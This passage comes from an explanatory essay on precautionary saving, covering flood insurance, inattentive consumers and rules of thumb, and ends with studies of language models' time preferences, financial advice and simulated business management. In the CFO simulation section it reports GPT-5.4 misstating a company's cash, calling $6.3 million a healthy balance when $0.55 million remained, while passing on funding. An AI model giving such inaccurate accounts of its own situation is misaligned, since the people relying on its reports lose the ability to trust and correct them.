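Experiments can separate these explanations by telling people the odds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes one with large sums at stake and very small chances of loss. Even when people knew the exact probabilities, many would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and the rest offered more. Those participants knew they were missing information and became more cautious, as predicted by the argument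 that limited agents keep larger reserves. A homeowner who has never thought about floods doesn't know that any information is missing, and so lacks this reason to be cautious.

### What a flood teaches

People who have just been through a flood are less likely to ignore the risk. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in American communities from 1990 to 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a major flood and was 9 percent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years it was not clearly different from its level in the year before the flood.

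Prices don't explain this pattern, because the federal program does not raise a homeowner's rate after a flood. New information is not a good explanation either, since most communities have decades of flood records. If a town had 8 floods in 50 years, its estimated yearly risk is 16 percent, and another flood the following year raises that only to 18 percent. But someone who moved there six years ago, has seen one flood, and judges only from those years will raise their estimate from 17 to 29 percent after a second. If ten years without a flood follow, their estimate falls to 12 percent.

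Gallagher found that a model in which people use the full 50-year record could not reproduce the rise and decline in insurance, but a model that gives recent floods more weight could. Residents may forget old floods, or newcomers may never learn of them. The evidence that newcomers explain the pattern is mixed. Insurance declined faster in towns with growing populations, but counties where many people moved in did not show a larger jump after floods.

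Television also influenced whether people bought flood insurance. After a flood, insurance rose about a third as much in unflooded communities that shared a local television market with the flooded ones as it did in the flooded communities themselves. The increase was just as large where the two had very different flood histories, so people were not judging how relevant their neighbors' experience was to them.

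Dropping a policy later is not always a mistake. Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more than the program's own estimate of their expected damage, to cover its running costs. Wagner's lower prices come from comparing premiums with actual claims in high-risk zones. A 40 percent markup would cancel the benefit of insuring the $60,000 loss in the table above, though larger losses would still be worth insuring. A bad experience can also make people save more, which the next section covers.

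### Description and experience

People can learn about flood risk from a map that gives the odds, or from a few years of mostly dry weather near a river. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish between decisions from description, in which people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and decisions from experience, in which people know only the outcomes they have seen. In one experiment, people sampled the outcomes of each option as often as they liked before choosing one for real money. These people gave rare outcomes too little weight, whereas people who read the odds tend to give them too much. Hertwig (2009) notes that researchers had mostly described people as oversensitive to rare events, for example in overestimating the chance of food poisoning.

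Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If an event has a yearly probability of p, the chance of not seeing it in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Years of experience | Chance of never seeing a 1-in-100 event | Chance of never seeing a 1-in-10 event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% |
| 50 | 61% | 1% |

After 20 years, 82 percent of people have never seen a disaster that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. If they judge by experience alone, they will put its probability at zero. The other 18 percent have seen it at least once, so they will put its yearly probability at 5 percent or more. The average estimate is correct, but most people's estimates are too low and the rest are at least five times too high. Severe shocks can be missing from an AI system's training data for the same reason, as a later section discusses.

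Small samples are only part of the cause. In later experiments, people gave rare outcomes too little weight in their choices even after seeing them at their true frequency. The same people overestimated the probability of those outcomes when asked to state it. Someone can therefore know that floods happen and still ignore the risk when deciding whether to buy insurance.

Homeowners are supposed to receive a flood map when they buy, but Gallagher's results suggest that recent floods influence them much more.

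### Caution in the laboratory and overpayment for small losses

People do not always neglect small probabilities. A 1 percent chance of losing $60 and a 10 percent chance of losing $6 both cost 60 cents on average, but a risk-averse person should care more about insuring the larger loss. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) held the average loss and the insurer's markup constant and found that people bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. They designed their experiment to avoid flaws in earlier ones, which had found the opposite. They conclude that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, something other than the low probability must be responsible.

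Kunreuther and Pauly's *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* reports an online experiment that had people decide repeatedly whether to insure against a hurricane, knowing the probability and size of the loss. Of the participants, 63 percent behaved as expected-utility theory predicts. This is evidence against a general blindness to small probabilities, but the experiment doesn't test whether people would look up a flood risk on their own.

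Real insurance purchases show that people can also be too cautious. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010; main figures reproduced in Schilbach, 2020, *Psychology and Economics*) studied the deductibles chosen by about 50,000 customers of a home insurance company. Almost half chose a $500 deductible, which cost about $100 a year more than a $1,000 one. They made claims at a rate of 4.3 percent a year, so the lower deductible saved them at most $21.50 a year on average. The household with $300,000 and a risk aversion of 3 would pay only about 15 cents more than that for the lower deductible.

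One customer chose a $250 deductible at $661 a year over a $1,000 deductible at $504. The extra $157 could save at most $750 per claim, so it would pay off on average only if the customer expected a claim about every five years. Customers with the $250 deductible made one about every 20 years.

Many households would struggle to find an extra $500 after a loss, which could make a low deductible more attractive. But a customer who took the higher deductible and set aside the $100 each year would have the $500 in five years, and would typically go more than 20 years between claims. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2012) used similar data and found that people choose deductibles as if small probabilities were considerably larger than they are.

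People may overweight a risk when a seller points it out and overlook it when they have to think of it themselves. Insurers offer a choice of deductibles to everyone who buys a policy, while flood insurance is a separate purchase. This explanation is more likely than a single threshold below which people ignore risks, which would have to lie between the 1 percent chance of a flood and the 4 percent chance of a household claim.

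People therefore seem to misdirect their precautions as well as take too few, at least across the population. Sydnor's customers and Wagner's uninsured homeowners are different people, and neither study shows how often one household both overpays for a low deductible and goes without flood insurance. Such a household could gain by spending that extra money on flood insurance instead. By Wagner's figures, coverage in high-risk flood zones cost roughly $4.30 a year per $1,000, so the $100 that customers spent on a lower deductible would buy about $23,000 of coverage.

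## When limits make people save more

Paying too much for a low deductible is one way to take too much precaution. In several models of saving, an agent's limits also make it hold a larger buffer, as the original argument predicts. These models have different kinds of limits, and some lower saving when circumstances change.

### Checking finances only occasionally

*Inattentive Consumers* (Reis, 2004; published in a journal in 2006) models people for whom checking their finances and making a new plan takes effort, so they do it only occasionally. Between plans they spend a preset amount, and unexpected changes in income raise or lower their bank balance.

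An earlier version, Reis (2003), solves a simple case. A consumer lives forever and has the exponential utility of the two-period model, with risk aversion a. Income has variance σ² each period. Savings grow by a factor of R, which is 1.015 if interest is 1.5 percent, and the consumer is just patient enough to want steady spending. Each new plan costs K, and the consumer makes one every T periods.

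By the time of the next plan, the surprises in income have accumulated with interest, so the consumer's wealth has a variance of

(σ²/R²) × (R^(2T) − 1)/(R² − 1)

The consumer will then adjust spending by R − 1 for each dollar of surprise, which amounts to living off the interest. Future spending is therefore uncertain, and a prudent consumer saves more now because of it. Setting the value of a dollar today equal to its expected value at the next plan gives

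spending = (R − 1)W − (R − 1)K/(R^T − 1) − (aσ²/2R²) × (R − 1)(R^T + 1)/(R + 1)

where W is savings plus the present value of expected wages. The second term sets money aside for future planning, and the third is precautionary saving. The third term grows with T, which confirms Reis's result that consumers who plan less often save more against risk.

The effect is small, however. Planning every T periods instead of every period multiplies precautionary saving by (R^T + 1)/(R + 1). At 1.5 percent interest a quarter, a consumer who plans every two years saves only 5.5 percent more for precaution than one who plans every quarter. Even one who plans once a decade saves only 40 percent more.

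The 2004 version applies the model to American income data. A planning cost of $30 is enough to make a consumer with an average income of $6,926 a quarter wait more than two years between plans. By the paper's formula, this consumer spends about $6.90 a quarter less than someone who could plan for free. Half of that covers the cost of planning. The other half, about $3.40, is extra saving against risk, on top of the roughly $53 a quarter that a fully attentive consumer would already save for that purpose.

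Reacting late does so little harm because the consumer can borrow freely and has unlimited time to make up for a surprise. A family that couldn't borrow would be hurt more by discovering two years late that its income had fallen.

Very high planning costs reverse the result. Reis shows that some people would then do better to fix the amount they save, never plan again and spend the rest of their income. These people save less than those who plan occasionally. Reis puts their share at about a third of Americans. But with the income data above, a consumer would do this only if each plan cost well over $100,000, so planning costs are unlikely to explain why most people who live from paycheck to paycheck do so.

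Inattention lowers saving in Gabaix's model because the agent leaves income risk out of its calculation. In Reis's model, inattention raises saving because consumers miss news about their income but know exactly how risky that income is and how long they will go without checking it.

### Seeing one's wealth imprecisely

People may also check often but get only a rough idea of what they have. Luo, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Rational inattention and the dynamics of consumption and wealth in general equilibrium*, model consumers who can process only a limited amount of information about their total wealth, including future wages. Each year, new information removes a share θ of their uncertainty about it. Their precautionary saving is

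G × arω²/2, where G = θ/(1 − (1 − θ)(1 + r)²)

Here r is the interest rate and ω² is the variance of yearly surprises to total wealth. With perfect information, θ and G are both 1.

| Share of uncertainty removed each year (θ) | Precautionary saving compared with perfect information, at 3.41% interest |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times |
| 20% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times |

These consumers react only partly to real changes in their wealth, which makes their spending steadier and gives them less need to save as a precaution. But they also react to their own mistakes about how much they have, and this adds more risk than their partial reaction removes.

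The amount of extra saving depends on θ, which nobody has measured directly for households. Luo and colleagues note that a value of 0.5 fits many surveys of forecasters, but they need about 0.1 to match how widely consumption and wealth vary between households. A value of 0.5 implies hardly any extra precaution, while 0.1 implies a great deal. People may also be able to choose how much information to process. If so, they watch their finances more closely when income becomes more volatile, which offsets part of the increase in saving.

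Total saving doesn't necessarily rise when everyone becomes more cautious, either. In this model, one person's savings are another person's loan, so when everyone tries to save more, the interest rate falls until total saving returns to its original level. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the rate from 3.41 to 2.89 percent. If people could also invest in building factories and houses, total saving would rise somewhat.

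*The Rigidity of Choice* (Tutino, 2008) explains more intuitively why poor information leads to caution. A risk-averse person who is unsure what they can afford keeps spending low until they have learned enough to be confident, and their savings grow in the meantime. They cut back at once after bad news but wait to confirm good news before spending more. In Tutino's simulations, this asymmetry increases saving, and spending peaks later in life for people who process information slowly. The abstract of the journal version, *Rationally inattentive consumption choices* (Tutino, 2013), still reports the asymmetry but does not mention higher saving, so this is weaker support than the other two models provide.

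### Memories of unemployment

The best evidence from real households concerns people who have lived through unemployment. *Scarred Consumption* (Malmendier and Shen, 2024) uses American survey and shopping data to build an index of each household's past exposure to unemployment, both its own and that of its region or country, giving recent episodes more weight. Households with more exposure spent less, even with current income, wealth and employment held constant. The analysis also accounts for each household's usual level of spending, so lifelong thrift does not explain the result.

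Malmendier and Shen explain this by suggesting that people who have seen more unemployment come to think it more likely. The limit is that people judge a risk from their own short history, much as homeowners do with floods. These households save more than similar ones with luckier histories, but the finding does not show that they save too much, since the luckier households may be the ones who misjudge the risk.

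*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which people learn from experience how much their savings are worth to them, without ever estimating the chance of unemployment.

### A consumer that learns by reinforcement

Kaplowitz's consumer has savings a and income y, and chooses how much to keep for next quarter, a′. A small neural network with adjustable weights φ estimates the future value of entering the next quarter with those savings, V(y, a′; φ). The consumer picks the a′ that maximizes

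u(Ra + y − a′) + γV(y, a′; φ)

The first part is the utility of what they spend now, and γ is the discount factor. Next quarter's income, y′, then arrives, and the consumer compares the best they can now do with what they expected:

ε = γ × (max over a″ of [u(Ra′ + y′ − a″) + γV(y′, a″; φ)] − V(y, a′; φ))

If things turn out worse than expected, the surprise ε is negative. The consumer then changes the weights:

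new φ = φ + λ × ε × ∇V(y, a′; φ)

Here λ is the learning rate, and ∇V measures how much each weight affects the estimate. The consumer adjusts each weight in proportion to the surprise and to that weight's effect on the estimate. The simulations use Adam, a more elaborate version of this step that is less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

One bad quarter changes the estimated value of every level of savings, because the same weights produce all the estimates, but it has the most effect on levels close to what the consumer currently holds. Suppose the consumer values one, two and three months of savings at 10, 12 and 13. They lose their job while holding one month of savings, and the update lowers these values by 1, 0.6 and 0.3, to 9, 11.4 and 12.7. A second month of savings now adds 2.4 instead of 2, so the consumer saves more.

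Kaplowitz started the network very close to the ideal reasoner's solution, so any later difference comes from experience. In one test, two learners began with the same savings, and then one had four quarters of unemployment while the other had four quarters of work.

| Recent history | With low savings | With high savings |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters of unemployment | Saves more than an ideal reasoner | Saves less |
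| Four quarters of work | Saves less | Saves less |

The learner that had been unemployed saved less when its savings were high because the update had little effect at that level. The same learning rule can therefore produce too much saving or too little, depending on the consumer's history and wealth. In the main simulation of 50 learners, those with more past unemployment spent less than the others, but average spending after 50 quarters was still higher than an ideal reasoner's, so this limit lowered saving overall. In a longer run with one learner, the systematic error took until quarter 240 to mostly disappear, which is 60 years and longer than most careers.

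The model also reproduces how households spend extra money. Ganong, Greig and colleagues found that, during the pandemic, unemployed people who had previously held little cash spent 53 cents of each extra dollar of benefits within a month, compared with 29 cents for those who had held more. The corresponding figures for Kaplowitz's learners were 50 and 34 cents. When Kaplowitz instead simulated an ideal reasoner who overestimated the risk of unemployment, spending fell, but so did the amount spent from each extra dollar, which does not fit the data.

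These figures make the match look closer than it is. The gap in MPCs depends on when the learners are sorted into groups, and it mostly disappears if they have already been learning for 15 quarters or more. Past unemployment also reduces the learners' spending much less than it reduces real households' spending. The coefficient is −0.038, compared with Malmendier and Shen's −0.280, although the two estimates use periods of different lengths.

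### Simple rules

A person who cannot calculate the best plan may follow a rule instead. In Binswanger's model in *Towards Understanding Life Cycle Saving of Boundedly Rational Agents*, people aim to afford a minimum level of consumption in a future worst case and a certain standard of living in a normal one. They do not have to predict their own later decisions.

A rule that protects a minimum can lead to a large buffer because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose a household earns 1 this year and wants at least 0.3 next year even if it earns nothing. It saves 0.3 whether the chance of earning nothing is one in ten or one in a hundred. In the two-period model with a risk aversion of 3, the best amounts are 0.18 and 0.03, respectively. But the rule protects only against losses the household has thought of. If the worst loss it imagines is a fifth of its income, it will save nothing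 for this goal.

Winter, Schlafmann and Rodepeter (2011), in *Rules of Thumb in Life-Cycle Saving Decisions*, measured how much households lose by following simple saving rules. They simulated 100,000 households under each of three rules. The first is to spend all current income. The second, the permanent-income rule, is to spread current wealth and expected future income evenly over the rest of life. The third, from the economist Angus Deaton, is to spend up to one's expected income, plus 30 percent of anything earned above it, and keep the rest for bad years. The table gives the percentage by which spending would have to rise every year to make up for using each rule instead of the optimal plan.

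| High school graduates with uncertain lifespans | Temporary income shocks, risk aversion of 3 | Lasting income shocks, risk aversion of 3 | Lasting income shocks, risk aversion of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all income | 21.1% | 11.0% | 118.5% |
| Permanent income | 7.1% | 3.6% | 39.1% |
| Deaton's rule | 5.6% | 6.5% | 113.0% |

With moderate risk aversion, a household that uses the better rule in each setting loses well under 10 percent compared with the optimum. A household with limited ability to calculate can therefore do fairly well if it picks a suitable rule. People who strongly dislike risk lose far more, and they need a buffer most. Winter and colleagues also cite a survey in which people who used rules of thumb had about as much wealth as people who planned.

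Some of these rules lead households to save more than is optimal, though not always as a precaution. The permanent-income rule ignores risk, yet when income was certain, households that followed it built up more wealth than optimal planners, because the planners were impatient and the rule doesn't account for impatience. Deaton's rule doesn't provide for spending savings in retirement, so households that follow it can die with money they could have used.

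### Misjudging how long one will live

Real retirees also tend to spend their savings slowly, possibly because they expect to live longer than they probably will. In *The Impact of Biases in Survival Beliefs on Savings Behavior*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2017) compared Americans' estimates of their survival chances with life tables. On average, 50-year-olds underestimated their chance of reaching 80 by about 15 percentage points, and 85-year-olds overestimated their chance of reaching 95 by about 18.

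The researchers' formula produces both errors by moving people's beliefs from the true chance toward a middle value, much like the shrinkage toward a prior in Gabaix and Laibson's noise model. If beliefs move 40 percent of the way toward even odds, someone with a 90 percent chance of survival believes it is 74 percent, and someone with a 10 percent chance believes it is 26 percent.

Groneck and colleagues show that such beliefs need not make people both save too little when young and save too much when old. In their three-period model, old people save too much if, and only if, they overestimate their chance of surviving. Young people who expect to care a lot about late old age have a reason to save for it now, so they save too little only if they underestimate their chance of surviving by enough to outweigh that reason. People have too much wealth in old age only if their later oversaving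 also makes up for what they failed to save when young. Present bias alone cannot produce oversaving in this model.

Retirees who spend slowly are not necessarily making a mistake. They may be keeping money for medical bills or nursing care, or to leave to their children. The survey shows that old people's beliefs are wrong on average, but it doesn't show how much of their unspent wealth those beliefs explain.

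### Why the direction varies

The two-period formula can represent the main difference between limits that raise precaution and limits that lower it. Suppose a household takes account of a share m of the variance in its income, and adds an allowance w for mistakes it knows it makes about its own finances. Its precautionary saving is then

a(mσ² + w)/4

An ideal reasoner saves aσ²/4, so the household's limits raise precautionary saving only if w is greater than (1 − m)σ². Reis's consumers and those of Luo and colleagues have m = 1 and a positive w, so they save more than the ideal reasoner. Gabaix's agent saves less because its m is below 1 and its w is zero. People who overpay to insure small losses behave as if m were above 1 for those losses.

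The allowance often has to be large. If a household with a σ of 0.3 overlooks half the variance in its income, w must be at least 0.045 to compensate. That corresponds to errors about its own finances with a standard deviation of 21 percent of a year's income.

Cognitive limits therefore have no fixed effect on how much an agent saves as a precaution. The original argument holds for an agent that knows how large its errors are and leaves few risks out of its calculation. Kaplowitz's learner does not estimate risk, so whether it saves too much or too little depends on what has happened to it and how much it already has.

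## What language models save, spend and advise

Language models also have limited foresight and computing power, and models of household saving leave open whether such limits make an agent hold too much or too little in reserve. Since 2025, researchers have started to measure three things: whether a language model prefers a small payment soon or a larger one later, how much it tells people to save, and how it handles money it controls. Results for one do not reliably predict results for the others. For example, GPT-5.2 advises people to build large reserves, while GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, let a simulated lending business run out of cash every time.

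### Choosing between money now and money later

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices between an earlier payment and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model replied only with the number of the first question for which it would choose the 20 cents. They used these answers to calculate a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured how much the factor changed.

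Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to the largest possible change of 0.33. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when the prompt told them to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, the two models that followed the instruction, also chose patiently in the role of an AI or a finance minister, and less patiently when the prompt described a national disaster.

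The test was too coarse to measure how patient any of the models were. Someone who prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents now has a four-week discount factor of at least 0.95, which compounds to a yearly factor of at least 0.51. The test therefore could not distinguish a model that discounts by 4 percent a year from one that does not discount at all.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and a larger sum later. They summarized each model's answers with a discount rate k, where an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. This is the same kind of hyperbola as in Gabaix and Laibson's noise model. By this measure, all the models they tested were more patient than people.

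The researchers then kept each early payment and delay fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the early one, to find the amount at which the model's choice switched. This search gave the opposite of the earlier result.

| | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People in a control group, questionnaire | 0.013 | $72 |
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $93 |
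| Qwen3-4B, search (median) | 0.018 | $65 |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B, search (median) | 0.057 | $37 |

The figure for Qwen3-8B is especially uncertain, because the search found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. One possible reason for the reversal is that the models' training text included the published questionnaire or people's usual answers to it.

Qwen3-4B made worse choices when asked to reason first. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. In another case, while playing a patient with a heroin addiction, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. Both times, it wrote nearly the same reasoning, which argued for taking the money now. A model's stated reasons may therefore have little to do with its choice.

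Larger models did better in a second test, in which Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the smaller sum would arrive in time. On those prompts, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always took the smaller sum. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 took it about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first.

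When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait ten years for a larger sum in 94 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited in 94 percent of cases when the prompt listed the smaller sum first, but in only 17 percent when the larger sum came first. Even the consistent answers are not evidence of unusual patience, because waiting for the smallest of the larger sums, $100,000, earns about 18 percent a year, which most patient savers would accept. GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 only 62.5 percent of the time, but always waited for $300,000 or more.

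In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 more patient by altering its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of 3.4.

All of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may answer more consistently. The choices were also hypothetical. A model has no rent to pay and never receives the money, so its answers may reflect what people usually choose or what it would advise, and may not predict how it would manage its own resources.

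### Advice to households

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 until they died, at 90 at the latest.

Each year, the simulation gave each simulated person a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the respondent's figures replaced by the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts. In one case, a 26-year-old with $62,223 of after-tax income and $24,380 in savings asked how to enjoy life more without using up the savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' essential expenses and automatic investments of 15 to 25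 percent of pay. GPT-5 Mini converted this into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving.

The advice would greatly increase many people's buffers. In every age group, more than a fifth of the respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but virtually all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Ready cash came up in 84 percent of GPT-5.2's replies but only 6 percent of respondents' prompts. The recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher when a prompt mentioned worries such as inflation or a recession, and about 10 points lower when it mentioned financial hardship.

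Choukhmane and colleagues estimated which preferences would lead people in a life-cycle model to accumulate wealth and hold stocks as the advice recommended. They repeated this with two other language models, and with a structured prompt that listed all the relevant facts and asked for professional life-cycle planning.

| Model | Prompt | Annual discount factor (δ) | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
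| GPT-5.2 | Written by respondents | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Structured | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written by respondents | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written by respondents | 1.032 | 5.3 |

A δ above 1 means caring more about later years than the present one, which hardly anyone does. At 1.034, utility 30 years from now counts 2.7 times as much as utility today, while at 0.990 it counts 0.74 times as much. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people usually save less than their advisers recommend. The structured prompt produced a lower estimate, which suggests that part of the apparent patience came from how people asked.

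The advice was much worse on when to use savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and the recommended spending fell by about the same percentage. While receiving benefits, real households in the bank records described earlier cut their spending by much less than their income fell. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls, because people draw on their buffer. The fitted risk aversion of 5.3 implies that halving someone's spending makes an extra dollar about 39 times as valuable to them, so keeping the buffer intact at that point defeats its purpose.

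Saving a fixed share of income would produce both the large buffers and the failure to use them. Suppose someone earns $60,000 after tax, saves 20 percent and has $50,000 in the bank. If their income falls to $30,000, under this rule they would spend $24,000 and save another $6,000, even though they could keep spending $48,000 by withdrawing $18,000. GPT-5.2 seems to rely on rules of this kind, since 31 percent of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. In retirement, more than 98 percent of its recommended withdrawals were no more than 4 percent of assets, a limit financial advisers commonly use.

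Missing information does not explain the problem. When the researchers added the person's full finances to the respondents' prompts, recommended spending still fell almost as much after job loss as it had without that information. It fell less and recovered sooner with the structured prompt. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra made the same mistake as GPT-5.2 on the ordinary prompts.

The advice also varies when the request stays the same. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the standard deviation of recommended yearly spending was typically about $3,200. People who had never used AI for financial advice wrote prompts that led to 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 told them to save less. The study assumes that people follow the advice exactly and does not show how many would.

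### Windfalls in a simulated town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to each other, and some owned businesses. In one version, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees after the first day, about a fifth of the typical agent's wealth.

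Thirteen days later, these agents still held 96.7 percent of the money, which implies an MPC of 3.3 percent. They had spent 200 rupees more than the other agents, which gives a similar estimate of 4 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Regmi and colleagues contrast these figures with human MPCs of 20 to 50 percent and describe the agents as savers.

Thirteen days is a short time to judge that. An agent that planned to spend its windfall evenly over a year would have spent 3.6 percent of it by then, almost exactly what the researchers found. The human MPCs given earlier cover a month to a year. The agents may also have had little use for the money, since the main thing for sale in the town was food. Agents without the windfall spent only about 1,900 rupees each over the same period, so an MPC of 30 percent would have required those who received it to buy almost 80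 percent more.

All the agents in this experiment ran on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the result may not hold for other models. When the researchers ran the town without windfalls on gpt-oss-20b, median wealth was 23 percent lower and agents changed places in the wealth ranking much more. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth, though the comparison was small.

### Running out of cash

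*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) uses a simulation called EnterpriseArena to test whether a model can build a reserve before it needs one. Each of 11 models managed the finances of a consumer lending company with $15 million in cash. Each month for 11 years, the model could look up information and then had to take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, seek funding, or pass. Funding took one to six months to arrive, and a negative cash balance ended the run.

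Only 16 percent of runs lasted the full 11 years. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened, and the companies that survived had usually raised money beforehand. The table shows the results for some of the models and for two finance professionals who did the same task.

| | Runs that survived | Months spent closing the books | Months spent seeking funding | Months passed | Average amount raised |
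|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% | $207.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 28.1% | 13.5% | 58.4% | $92.4 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 82.9% | $61.9 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 26.4% | 4.1% | 69.5% | $31.3 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 0% | 5.2% | 94.8% | $25.9 million |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 20.1% | 3.5% | 76.1% | $9.1 million |
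| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 99.1% | $1.7 million |

These survival rates are rough. They are averages over five runs, so the gap between 80 and 20 percent is three companies. The human comparison group is also very small. It consists of two people who appear to be the same experts who had checked the simulator's finances, which may have given them an advantage.

Han and colleagues describe one of GPT-5.4's failed runs. In the first month, the model read the accounts and noted that the company's survival depended on slower lending growth or new capital. It then ran a forecast that showed cash doubling within a year, and dropped the concern. Cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24, almost ran out in month 34, recovered, and ran out for good in month 59. GPT-5.4 kept passing on new funding, explaining that it would only dilute the shareholders or add unnecessary debt.

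GPT-5.4 was also using old figures. In month 58, it described $6.3 million as a healthy balance when the company had only $0.55 million. The simulation erased the model's conversation every month, apart from a notepad, so the model may have lost track of the cash balance rather than decided to take a risk. Checking the balance once a month would have lowered the final score by only $660,000 over the full 11 years, compared with the professionals' average score of $152.2 million.

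*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, November 2026) gives a simpler example of agents failing to stay solvent. Agents in groups of four drew materials from a shared stock over eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units and lost 20 per period, and the simulation removed any agent whose reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, an agent had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8, or 13.75, units per period.

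Thirteen of the 60 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 became insolvent, with an average take of 13.4. The failure rate was 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 32 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. The agents could have taken up to 36 units a period without harming anyone, because the simulation granted every request in full and the stock never collapsed. But the prompt had described the stock as something the group needed to preserve, and Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed this description even when it led to their own insolvency.

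Each agent's costs were fixed and known in advance, so this was not a test of precaution against random shocks. It does show that agents can fail to keep enough for themselves even when calculating the required amount takes one line of arithmetic.

### Whether inaction explains both results

The town's agents seem to hoard money, while GPT-5.4 let its company go broke. Both outcomes could result from doing nothing, because a windfall stays in the account if the agent ignores it, and a company can run out of cash if nobody refinances it. An observer would call the first agent thrifty and the second reckless, though neither had decided anything about reserves.

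Some evidence fits this explanation. Business owners in the town could change their prices at any time, but even when tourism multiplied business revenue by 4.6, they changed only about 0.3 percent of their prices. GPT-5.2's investment advice was similarly passive. It told people where to put new savings but rarely told them to rebalance what they already had, so the share they held in stocks drifted with the market.

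Other evidence counts against it. The town's agents neglected prices but were not idle in general, taking about 28,000 actions per run. One of their most frequent actions was inviting another agent to talk, which they kept trying even though it failed 97 percent of the time, usually because of a limit on conversations. In the lending company, Mistral-Small-24B passed less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but never survived. Qwen3.5-397B studied forecasts repeatedly but did not seek emergency funding until it had $261,000 left, which was too late.

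Inaction cannot explain why the Claude agents became insolvent, because they had to name an amount in every period and chose one that was too low. It also does not fit the advice to unemployed people, which called for large spending cuts. A habit of following whatever rule the prompt or training text suggests would fit both cases better. Inaction could still plausibly explain the results for the windfalls and for GPT-5.4's company, but these involved different models, and nobody has shown that one model behaves both ways.

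### An experiment with defaults

A windfall that sits in an account cannot reveal why the agent left it there. Suppose an agent would like to spend a share x of its windfall, but has only a probability q of considering the matter at all. If the money stays put unless the agent acts, the average share spent is

qx

An agent that wants to spend 3.5 percent and always considers the question will spend the same amount, on average, as an agent that wants to spend 35 percent, as many people do, but has only a one-in-ten chance of considering it.

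Changing the default would distinguish them. A researcher could set up a standing order that spends the whole windfall on useful goods unless the agent changes it. The average share spent would then be

1 − q + qx

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives 1 − q, the probability that the agent never considers the question. A third version would measure x directly by requiring the agent to name an amount before continuing.

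| Share of the windfall spent | Kept by default | Spent by default | Agent must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always considers it, wants to spend 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
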